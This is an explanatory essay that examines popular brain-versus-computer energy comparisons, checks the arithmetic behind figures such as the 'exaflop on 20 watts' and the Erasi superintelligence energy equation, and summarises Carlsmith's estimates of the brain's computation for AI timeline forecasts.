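# Brain versus machine efficiency comparisons and the AI forecasts built on them

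## What is being compared when a brain is set against a computer?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb, while the largest supercomputers draw tens of millions of watts. Engineers, physicists and journalists often compare the two figures. Some do so to argue for new kinds of chip, others to argue that AI is wasteful or that machines as capable as people are many decades away. A few have used brain figures to argue that such machines are close. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability are called AI timelines.

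Advait Madhavan makes a typical comparison in *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards agency. He writes that the brain performs a billion billion operations per second on 20 watts, and that the supercomputer Frontier needs a million times as much power to do the same number. In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, published in Scientific American in September 2026, Riaz also gives the brain 20 watts but does not count operations. Riaz instead writes that AI uses "vast computing infrastructure and energy" to reproduce a small part of what brains do. Madhavan is comparing energy per operation and Riaz is comparing energy for a certain amount of ability, so one could be right and the other wrong.

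### The units

A joule is a quantity of energy, and a watt is a rate of using it, equal to one joule per second. A device that draws one watt for an hour uses one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules. Lehigh University's *Electricity, Energy Quantities, and Power Units* gives the kilowatt-hour, the unit on electricity bills, as 3.6 million joules. A 20-watt brain uses 480 watt-hours, or 0.48 kilowatt-hours, a day.

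The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored much as in scientific notation. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaflop/s is 10^18, a thousand times as many. Because a watt is one joule per second, dividing FLOP/s by watts gives operations per joule, the basic measure of computing efficiency. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a summary of the standard supercomputer ranking, Frontier performs 1.353 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 24.6 million watts, which works out to 55 billion operations per joule.

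That figure assumes numbers 64 bits (binary digits) long. Numbers with more bits take more energy to multiply. Scientific work often needs all 64, while AI models can run on 16, 8 or even 4. Frontier reaches 11.4 exaflop/s on a benchmark that mixes in lower precisions, more than eight times its 64-bit score on the same hardware, so a speed in exaflop/s is hard to interpret without knowing the precision.

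AI systems also use computation in two ways, training and inference. Training fits a model to data by running it repeatedly and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters. Inference is each later use of the trained model. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, as much computation as labelling about a billion pictures.

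A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, or signalling cells. A neuron combines incoming signals and, when their joint effect crosses a threshold, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels to junctions called synapses, where it can release chemicals that push the next neuron towards or away from firing. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, and most people who define an "operation" for the brain choose this event. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, uses figures of about 6,000 synapses per neuron and an average of 0.7 spikes per second. At those figures, an average neuron receives about 4,200 signals a second and fires once every 1.4 seconds.

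A synapse corresponds loosely to a weight in an artificial neural network, and a synaptic event to a multiplication by that weight. Synapses store memory where they process signals, whereas ordinary chips keep memory and processor apart and use energy to move data between them. Synapses also change with experience, so a brain has no separate training phase.

### Why watts alone settle nothing

Power draw alone doesn't measure a computer's efficiency, because it leaves out how much computing the machine does. In TOP500's June 2026 figures, JUPITER Booster in Germany draws 15,794 kilowatts and KAIROS in Toulouse draws 46. JUPITER Booster draws about 343 times as much power, though the two machines share the same architecture and Nvidia chips.

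Now give both the same job, say 10^21 operations. JUPITER, at 1.000 exaflop/s, finishes in 1,000 seconds and uses about 4,400 kilowatt-hours. KAIROS, at 3.046 petaflop/s, needs 3.8 days and uses about 4,200. The 343-fold gap has shrunk to about 5 percent, because the big machine was doing 328 times as much every second. (TOP500's separate efficiency ranking gives KAIROS a somewhat better score than this division does, which would make the gap 16 percent.)

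A comparison also has to specify the task fairly closely, because a computer's measured speed depends on it. The supercomputer El Capitan reaches 1,809 petaflop/s on the benchmark that sets its rank, but 17.41 petaflop/s on a second one that depends much more on memory. Carlsmith makes the general point that FLOP/s measure only one aspect of computing power, since arithmetic units sit idle if data cannot reach them in time.

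A brain's power use barely changes with the work it does. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reported on a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who concluded that effortful, goal-directed tasks use only 5 percent more energy than rest. The brain therefore uses about 20 watts whether a person is doing hard mathematics or resting. A 20-watt light bulb uses the same power but computes nothing, so power alone doesn't measure computation.

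### Four different comparisons

Most claims about brains and machines rest on one of four comparisons. Mistakes usually come from using a number from one comparison to draw a conclusion about another.

The simplest comparison is of power drawn. A brain draws about 20 watts, while one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws hundreds. This is the right comparison for an engineer who has to fit a computer into a battery-powered robot. It cannot show which system is more efficient because, as Olin-Ammentorp objects, it ignores how much work each one does. The figures also depend on the system boundary, meaning what is counted. A chip, the server around it and the data centre with its cooling equipment give three different figures. Counting a person's whole body instead of just the brain raises the human figure from about 20 watts to about 100.

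Energy per elementary operation is power divided by the number of small steps performed per second. For a chip, the manufacturer or a benchmark supplies that number. For a brain, someone has to estimate it. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.7 spikes per second and divides by 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. The hard part is deciding whether one such event equals one multiplication. Olin-Ammentorp treats them as equal, but calls this "undoubtedly reductive". *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of a civilisation's computing, also uses 20 watts but expresses the brain's output in floating-point operations. Its range, 50 to 5,000 trillion per joule, does not overlap with Olin-Ammentorp's.

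A third approach compares the energy used per finished task, regardless of the inner workings. People converse at around 200 words a minute, or 0.3 seconds a word, so a brain running on 20 watts uses about 6 joules per word. For a language model, Olin-Ammentorp doubles the measured energy per token (a word or a piece of one), counting two tokens per word. It is then debatable whether the tasks are equal. A speaker's brain is also seeing, balancing and keeping the body alive, and Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy for all of that towards the words, arguing that none of it is optional. A chip in a data centre answers many users at once, so its energy per word depends on how many share it.

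The comparison can also include the energy used for learning. Olin-Ammentorp counts human learning at the whole-body rate of 100 watts, which gives about 22,000 kilowatt-hours over 25 years, and equates that with the energy used to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Counting only the brain would cut the human figure to about 4,400 kilowatt-hours. One could also argue for including the energy used by the evolution that shaped the brain, or by the failed experiments that preceded a successful training run. Engineers can copy a trained model using almost no energy, while every child has to learn from the start, so it is not obvious how many users the training energy should be divided among.

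Whether the brain or the machine is more efficient can depend on what is compared. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain is more efficient than most AI chips per synaptic operation, less efficient than language models per word, and far more efficient at learning.

### From a gap to a date

A ratio becomes a forecast when somebody asks how long hardware will take to close it. The physicist Lawrence Krauss supplied an unusually clear specimen. Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, reckoned that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, or 10^13 watts, against 10 watts for the brain. That is a gap of 10^12. He put the doubling time for operations per watt at about three years. The rest is arithmetic:

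Number of doublings = log₂(gap) = log₂(10^12) ≈ 40

Waiting time = doublings × doubling time = 40 × 3 years = 120 years

Parity would therefore arrive around 2135.

Because the method takes the logarithm of the gap, a tenfold error in the gap shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, or ten years at Krauss's pace. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion. Carlsmith's plausible range for brain-equivalent compute, the FLOP/s sufficient for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, runs from 10^13 to 10^17. With everything else fixed, those four orders of magnitude still move the date by 40 years.

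The same reasoning can produce early dates. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts Carlsmith treats as the classic ones, asked when available hardware would match the brain's processing power, regardless of how much electricity it used. A forecast of this kind is too early if it underestimates the brain's processing power.

An energy gap between brains and computers can determine when capable AI will arrive only if five empirical claims are true. Evidence can support or overturn each one separately.

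1. The brain figure is right. This covers both the watts and the operations. Krauss used 10 watts where most writers use 20, a difference of a single doubling. The count of operations leaves room for far larger errors.

2. Both sides use the same unit. Anders Sandberg, in a reply to Krauss called *Energetics of the brain and AI*, conceded that such estimates involve "apples-to-oranges" comparisons, because one processor operation may or may not correspond to one FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* carries a similar warning about its own table, in which one row counts operations on single bits and the others count FLOP, each of which takes many bit operations.

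3. A machine must match the brain operation for operation. This comes close to being true by definition for a brain simulation, a program that reproduces the activity of neurons. For an AI that only has to do the tasks, it is an assumption. Carlsmith offers the analogy of a builder who wants a brick bridge and has only a steel one to study. The builder might work out how many bricks would do the job of that steel, and so learn that this many is enough. The smallest number that some other design could manage would remain unknown.

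4. AI must reach energy parity before it matters. Krauss's 120 years is the wait until a machine draws as little power as a brain. It doubles as a date for human-level AI only if a machine that draws a hundred or a thousand times as much would be useless, or impossible to power.

5. Only hardware improves. The doublings refer to operations per joule, and the number of operations that a task requires stays frozen for the entire wait. That leaves out algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. It also leaves out the possibility that the software comes late. Carlsmith notes that hardware able to run a capable system is no use until someone has created the system, and that training one takes far more computation than running it.

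## Where do the popular brain-versus-computer figures come from?

Articles that compare brains with machines often repeat two figures. One is the exaflop/s that the brain supposedly performs on 20 watts, which would make it a million times more efficient than the Frontier supercomputer. The other is the 2.7 billion watts that an AI would supposedly need to match a brain running on 12. Both come from estimates of what it would take to simulate a brain.

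### An exaflop on 20 watts

Advait Madhavan's NIST post gives no reference for the exaflop figure. When a reader asked in the comments what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it, Madhavan pointed to an appendix in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He said its estimates ranged from roughly 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and described them as back-of-the-envelope work. The exaflop was therefore an estimate rather than a measurement, and the post used the top of the range Madhavan gave. Using the bottom would reduce the millionfold gap with Frontier to roughly a thousandfold.

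The appendix is a table of other people's published guesses, many of which fall outside that ballpark. Ralph Merkle scaled up from the retina and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Jack Tuszynski got 10^28 by treating microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, as bits that switch every nanosecond. These estimates differ by up to sixteen orders of magnitude.

Only two rows of the table contain the figure 10^18. In one, Malickas multiplied 10^11 neurons by 100 to 10,000 synapses each, and then by 100 to 1,000 signals per second. The result, 10^15 to 10^18, is exactly the range Madhavan quoted, and its upper end, the exaflop, comes from taking the highest assumption at every step. A rate of 1,000 signals per second is more than 1,400 times the average of 0.7 that Olin-Ammentorp uses. Using 0.7 instead reduces 10^18 to 7 × 10^14.

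The other row is for a model that divides each of 10^11 neurons into 10,000 compartments, or small pieces of membrane, and solves the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the voltage in each, using 1,200 operations per compartment. The total is 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second only if those 1,200 operations cover a whole second. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom allow about 1,000 operations per compartment for every millisecond, which would make the total about a thousand times larger. The exaflop estimate is therefore either much too high or much too low, depending on which row one trusts.

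The roadmap's main text has its own estimates, and these show most clearly what kind of number the exaflop is. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to know how large a computer someone would need to run a working copy of a brain in real time. The answer depends on how much detail the copy includes:

| What the copy reproduces | FLOP/s needed |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
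| Voltages in every compartment of every neuron | 10^22 |
| Chemistry of the cell's metabolism as well | 10^25 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The inputs printed for the second row multiply to 10^19, so the roadmap's figure of one exaflop (10^18) may be ten times too low. The roadmap describes its counts as "quite debatable". More importantly, each entry is the computing power needed for a particular kind of copy of the brain.

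The computing power needed to simulate a brain does not measure how fast the brain computes. The roadmap also estimates the requirement for simulating all the sound in a room two metres on each side, at up to 16 trillion FLOP/s, but the air in the room is not performing those operations. Crediting the air with them would make it more efficient than any chip ever made, in operations per joule, because it needs no power supply. Measuring the brain by literal floating-point arithmetic gives an equally odd result in the other direction. A person with a pencil takes several minutes to multiply two 16-digit numbers, about the precision of a 64-bit operation, so by that measure a human brain manages less than 0.01 FLOP/s.

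Frontier's half of the comparison is a real measurement, but of 64-bit arithmetic, which brains have no obvious use for. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer debuts world's fastest, breaking exascale barrier* reports 1.1 exaflop/s on that measure and 6.88 exaflop/s in the formats typical of machine learning. Madhavan's own post describes neurons as imprecise and argues that running large low-precision networks on a few high-precision processors wastes a great deal of energy. By that reasoning, the comparison should use the machine-learning score, which would cut the gap about sixfold.

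### How the exaflop spread

Spalding (2026), in *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*, an article for the news site IFLScience, quoted Madhavan's exaflop sentence and his Frontier comparison. She put the brain's energy needs at less than three bananas a day and Frontier's at three million. According to the article's standfirst, a brain can outperform "just about any computer out there". Even if the brain runs at one exaflop/s, it would only match Frontier, and El Capitan, at 1.8 exaflop/s, would be faster.

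The number also appears in technical literature. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025), a survey by an engineer at the chip company MediaTek, lists the human brain in the top row of a table of computing performance, at 1,000,000 teraflop/s (10^18 FLOP/s) and 40,000 teraflop/s per watt. Liang got the second figure by dividing the first by 25 watts, a power figure calculated from 516 kilocalories a day.

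Liang states the number format for every chip in the table, because the score depends on it. Nvidia's GB200 does four times as many operations per watt with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The brain's row has no format. Liang's text refers to 10^18 "operations" per second, but the table lists them as floating-point operations. Liang cites both the NIST post and the Sandberg and Bostrom roadmap for the figure, but Madhavan took the post's number from the roadmap, so there is only one source.

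The idea of a millionfold gap is older than Frontier. Popular Science's *How Much Power Does The Human Brain Require To Operate?* (2009) reported an estimate by Kwabena Boahen, a computer scientist at Stanford, that a robot with a processor as smart as a human brain would need at least 10 megawatts. *Discover* magazine, as quoted in Electricity Forum's *Only 20 watts needed to power the human brain*, gave 10 to 20 megawatts and added that a desktop computer used a million times as much energy per calculation as a brain.

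Strangely, the ratio stayed the same even though computers improved greatly between that claim and Madhavan's. Liang's table lists Titan, the leading supercomputer of 2012, at about 3 billion operations per joule. At that rate, Boahen's 10 megawatts would have supported 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. NIST's figure for the brain is about thirty times higher, so the estimate of the brain's performance rose along with the efficiency of computers.

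Other writers leave out the operations. Psychiatric Times' *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* (2026) compares the brain's 20 watts with the "thousands of watts" of large language models, without specifying a task or how many people the model is serving.

### 2.7 billion watts

The other figure comes from *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023), which estimates the power needed by a machine significantly more intelligent than humans. Stiefel and Coggan, neuroscientists at the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, doubted that anyone could sensibly express a brain's work in FLOP/s. They instead compared a living brain with a computer simulation of brain tissue from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reproduce a mouse brain in biological detail.

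Simulating 10 million neurons for one second of biological time took the project's computer more than eight hours at 270 kilowatts. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than life. The energy for one simulated second was

270,000 W × 28,800 s ≈ 7.8 × 10^9 joules

or about 2,160 kilowatt-hours.

Stiefel and Coggan then scaled up the simulation's power use by neuron count. A mouse brain has ten times as many neurons as the simulated circuit, and a human brain has about a thousand times as many as a mouse brain. Multiplying 270 kilowatts by 10,000 gives 2.7 gigawatts. This is the power for a hypothetical machine that would need eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity.

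Much of this disappeared as the number spread. Geeks Around Globe's *Your brain uses 12 watts, AI needs 2.7 billion* presents the figure as the Blue Brain Project's result from simulating a human brain, but the simulation had only one ten-thousandth as many neurons. The title also presents the power needed to simulate a brain as the power that "AI needs". The figure is far too low even for a simulation that keeps pace with a living brain. The scaled-up machine would have to do the same work 28,800 times faster, which at the same efficiency would take about 78 terawatts, some eight times Krauss's figure for a computer equal to a human mind.

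Stiefel and Coggan did make this correction for speed. They put the brain's advantage over the slow simulation at 9 × 10^8, multiplied by 3 × 10^4 for the slowness, and arrived at 2.7 × 10^13. They call this the relative efficiency of the human brain against silicon processors "running AI algorithms". It goes into what they named the Erasi equation, for Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence:

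E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one brain, 12 watts. The efficiency factor f is 2.7 × 10^13. G is the number of human brains that the machine must match, and s is the margin by which it must beat them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. For G they tried two values:

One brain: 12 × 2.7 × 10^13 × 1 × 3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^14 watts

All 8 billion: 12 × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 ≈ 7.78 × 10^24 watts

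The United States had about 1.2 × 10^12 watts of generating capacity in 2022, and the smaller result is about 800 times that. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, as ECOticias reported, which averages about 47 gigawatts. The smaller result is some 20,000 times that average. The larger result is around 2 percent of the Sun's total output.

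From this, Stiefel and Coggan concluded that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures. In an earlier draft, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they wrote more firmly that energy use "will prevent" such a system. They didn't call it impossible in principle in either version, and in the published paper they suggested that computers made of organic molecules might achieve superintelligence.

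### Checking the arithmetic

The 9 × 10^8 is a mistake. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the printed value. Energy gives a second check. Scaled up to a human brain, one simulated second costs 7.8 × 10^13 joules (Stiefel and Coggan print 7.7 × 10^13). A living brain uses 12 joules in a second. The ratio is 6.5 × 10^12, again about a quarter of the 2.7 × 10^13 that they put into their equation. The error then carries through to every result:

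| Quantity | Printed | Recomputed from the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the slow simulation ÷ power of a brain | 9 × 10^8 | 2.25 × 10^8 |
| Efficiency factor f, after correcting for speed | 2.7 × 10^13 | 6.5 × 10^12 |
| Machine three times better than one brain | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 2.3 × 10^14 W |
| Machine three times better than all brains | 7.78 × 10^24 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |

Correcting the division error lowers the smallest estimate of the power superintelligence would need from 800 times American generating capacity to about 200 times, which is still unachievable. The inputs are a bigger problem than the division error.

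For G, Stiefel and Coggan multiply by 8 billion, even though they write that a group's ability does not grow in proportion to its size. The efficiency factor, f, depends on which computer the Blue Brain Project used. That machine's 1,460 teraflop/s on 270 kilowatts works out to 5.4 billion operations per joule, about a tenth of what Frontier achieves. If the same program ran equally well on Frontier, f would drop about tenfold with no change in what is known about brains.

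### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

The calculation is relevant to AI only if a machine needs to do as much computing as a detailed simulation of a brain to match that brain's intelligence. Stiefel and Coggan state this premise explicitly, writing that equal intelligence is possible only with "the same magnitude of complexity of computations per time".

Stiefel and Coggan argue from biology that a single neuron does more than add up its inputs and fire. They cite experiments on human neurons in which the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, produced their own electrical spikes. A neuron's internal chemistry and gene activity also affect its output. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the electrical mechanism, but they insist that its units must have equally complex relationships between input and output. They write that the heavily simplified neurons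 of most network models "will certainly not suffice".

By their own numbers, running 10 million neurons in real time would take 270 kilowatts × 28,800, or about 780 watts per neuron, which is about the power of one H100 chip. If a computer needs that much power to match the intelligence of one neuron, a server with eight of these chips should have roughly the intelligence of eight neurons. Madhavan's NIST post mentions that computers drawing tens of thousands of watts have beaten the best human player of Go. At 780 watts each, 50,000 watts would run only 64 neurons, and a Go champion surely uses more than that to choose a move.

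Stiefel and Coggan respond to this sort of example by saying that success in a limited domain doesn't count. They grant that computers may be superhuman at chess, and they exclude maze navigation and written text as evidence of human-level intelligence. They have a point, since a Go program can do very little besides play Go, and doing one task with little computation doesn't prove that the whole range of human abilities needs little. But the premise is about how much computation an ability requires, and the Go program shows that at least one difficult ability needs vastly less than the premise implies. If every ability that a machine achieves with little computation stops counting as intelligence, no evidence could count against the premise.

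Their own example of a harder task is laying a footpath, which requires spatial planning and the use of several tools. They write that no AI system of 2023 had the computational performance for it. But a machine could fail at that job because it lacked computation, suitable hands, training data or software, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

The paper also compares a car with an ox. The two are very different, but pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work whichever one does it. That is true, but it counts against the Erasi equation. A car can do this task without reproducing the ox's muscle fibres, digestion or nerves, while the Blue Brain figure is equivalent to an estimate of the resources needed to simulate the ox.

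Simulating a brain takes so much computation because the computer has to calculate what happens in a real brain through physics. A simulation at the roadmap's level of detail, which tracks the voltage in each compartment of a neuron, updates every compartment 10,000 times per second, even when nothing is happening there. An average neuron fires 0.7 times per second, so for each spike the program computes about 14,000 steps in each of thousands of compartments. Someone studying how neurons work needs those steps, but an AI that has to translate a letter or plan a route only has to produce a good answer.

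A simulation-based figure such as f also can't measure the brain's efficiency, because it grows with every detail a programmer adds. Stiefel and Coggan call their estimate a lower bound because the Blue Brain simulation leaves out many features of real tissue, including glia (the brain's supporting cells), some kinds of learning at synapses and the direct electrical links between neurons. Adding these would raise f, and adding individual molecules would raise it by about twenty orders of magnitude if the roadmap's figures are right. The brain would still have the same abilities and use the same 12 watts.

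### The factor of 1,000

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate the objection that an AI need not copy biology. They reply that an emulation without precise biological detail might improve energy efficiency by a factor of 10^3, but that this would "only reduce, but not solve" the problem. They don't explain where the 10^3 comes from.

It looks too small. In the roadmap, going from compartment voltages to simple spiking neurons saves a factor of 10,000, and going on to groups of neurons saves ten million. Carlsmith's range for brain-equivalent compute, in the Open Philanthropy report, allows another comparison. Scaled to a human brain and speeded up to real time, the Blue Brain simulation would need

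1.46 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 28,800 ≈ 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s

The 2.7-billion-watt claim implies that the brain does about four million times as much computation as the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP/s. It also conflicts with the other popular claim, because it implies about 400,000 times as much computation as an exaflop brain would do.

Even a factor of 1,000 is enough to undo the paper's conclusion. It reduces the smaller Erasi result from 9.7 × 10^14 watts to 9.7 × 10^11, which is below the 1.2 × 10^12 watts of American generating capacity. With the division corrected, the figure is 2.3 × 10^11 watts, about a fifth of that capacity. The machine would still be enormous, but Stiefel and Coggan had argued that "any reasonable set of assumptions" leads to a requirement orders of magnitude beyond a large industrial nation, and their own concession about emulation leads to one below American capacity.

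They compare the Erasi equation to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy, and invite readers to put in other values. Suppose a machine three times better than one brain needs three times Carlsmith's upper figure, or 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. On hardware no more efficient than the Blue Brain computer, that takes about 55 megawatts, a little over twice what Frontier draws. Using his lower figure of 10^13 FLOP/s for one brain, the machine would take 5.5 kilowatts. Carlsmith could be wrong by a large factor, and a machine with enough FLOP/s would still need the right software. Still, for the published 9.7 × 10^14 watts to be right on the same hardware, his upper figure would have to be nearly twenty million times too low.

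*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) still cites the Erasi equation as having shown that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. Coggan had made the original calculation with Stiefel, and "mimicking the human brain" describes it more fairly than "superintelligence" did. The article also repeats the claim that the brain uses over a million times less power than the largest supercomputer. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues adapted the article from a white paper they had sent to the US government, which was asking for advice on a national AI research plan. Their case for funding brain-inspired hardware rests mainly on features of neural tissue, such as sparse connections and neurons that are silent most of the time, and it would be no weaker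 without the Erasi equation.

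## How much computation does the brain perform?

The exaflop and 2.7-billion-watt figures both began as estimates of what a computer would need to copy a brain. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith instead estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's work by any method. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the popular exaflop figure, would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10 percent.

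He defines the brain's work as any cognitive task that a human brain can do, judged only by inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and getting a perfect score on the Putnam, a mathematics competition, in six hours. Whether the machine is conscious doesn't matter for the estimate. If a task also needs a body, he counts only the brain's share of the work.

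Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and warned that the ones he spoke to may lean towards low figures. He had little settled neuroscience to work from. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. He also cites Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe every signal. They found interesting patterns but no useful description of how the chip processes information.

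*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of a longer report, describes four methods of estimating that power. Carlsmith applied one of these, the functional method, to two parts of the visual system.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 | Nobody knows which biological details matter |
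| Functional (retina) | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 | The networks may be far larger than the job requires |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Programs that classify images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Nobody knows what share of the brain does the same job |
| Limit | The least energy needed to erase bits | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | The brain may not compute by erasing bits |
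| Communication | How fast the brain moves signals around | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | He did not check the estimates |

He gives the mechanistic method the most weight.

### The mechanistic estimate by hand

The core of the mechanistic method is a single multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per synaptic event

Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per event. The combinations come out as follows:

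| Synapses | Spikes per second | Synaptic events per second | FLOP/s at 1 per event | FLOP/s at 100 per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1 | 10^13 | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| 10^14 | 1 | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^16 |
| 10^15 | 0.1 | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^16 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

Each of the two biological counts can change the estimate by a factor of ten. The amount of computation assigned to each event can change it by a factor of a hundred, and that amount is a modelling judgement rather than a measurement.

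The number of synapses is uncertain because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay shortly after death.

The firing rate matters more, because many older estimates got it badly wrong. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several authors used 100 as the average. Carlsmith relies mainly on energy instead. Lennie (2003) calculated how many spikes the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could support, and got an average of 0.16 per second for each neuron. Even with assumptions that understate the energy each spike uses, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Electrode recordings may show higher rates because they tend to pick up the most active neurons. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary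 visual cortex are nearly silent.

The low figure of 1 FLOP per event assumes that a spike only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount set by the synapse's strength. A program can represent that with one addition. One study found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for the addition. His FLOP is therefore a much less demanding operation than the 64-bit kind used to rank Frontier.

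The high estimate of 100 FLOP allows for complications. A spike's effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar (2010) allots 40 FLOP to calculating that curve. The remaining 60 FLOP are a safety margin.

### Firing and learning

A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires. One might expect this to cost almost nothing, since the brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons. But a synapse in Carlsmith's count costs something only when a spike arrives, whereas a program may have to check every neuron at every time step. With 10^11 neurons, his figures are:

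- **Low:** one simple operation every 10 milliseconds, as in an artificial neural network, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s.
- **Middle:** a simplified spiking neuron by Eugene Izhikevich, at 13 FLOP per millisecond, which gives about 10^15.
- **High:** the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for a neuron treated as a single compartment, at 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, which gives about 10^17.

He thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley version is more than the job requires, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to agree.

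The computation used for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Some changes are so slow that they hardly affect the total. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or vanished over two weeks. For faster changes, Carlsmith looks at existing learning rules. A classic rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables changing at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. All of these fit within 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, though he calls learning one of the largest uncertainties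 in the method.

The brain also signals in other ways. Some neurons release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue, some have direct electrical connections, and glia respond to nearby activity. Carlsmith accepts that several of these matter to what the brain can do, but doubts that they would add much computation, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. For example, releasing one packet of certain signalling molecules takes several hundred spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but one study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

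Strictly, one should add the estimates for synaptic signalling, firing and learning, which would give 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith leaves the range at 10^13 to 10^17 because he regards the factor of three as false precision.

### What could make the range too low

The estimate depends heavily on how often synapses are assumed to need updating. If a program has to update all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, it needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. The figure reaches an exaflop because it includes updates to inactive synapses. Some simulations do run this way, and Carlsmith treats the unneeded updates as an engineering problem rather than a feature of what the brain does. Finer time steps would raise the figure further. Neurons in an owl's hearing system detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, though he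 thinks such cases may be too rare to change the total much.

Dendrites could matter more. Simple models ignore the processing inside them that Stiefel and Coggan stressed. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers. Carlsmith calculates that their network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so doing the same for 10^11 neurons would take

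2 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

That is above the 10^21 he thinks a computer is unlikely to need. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor at the synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed its effects from the model neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate it.

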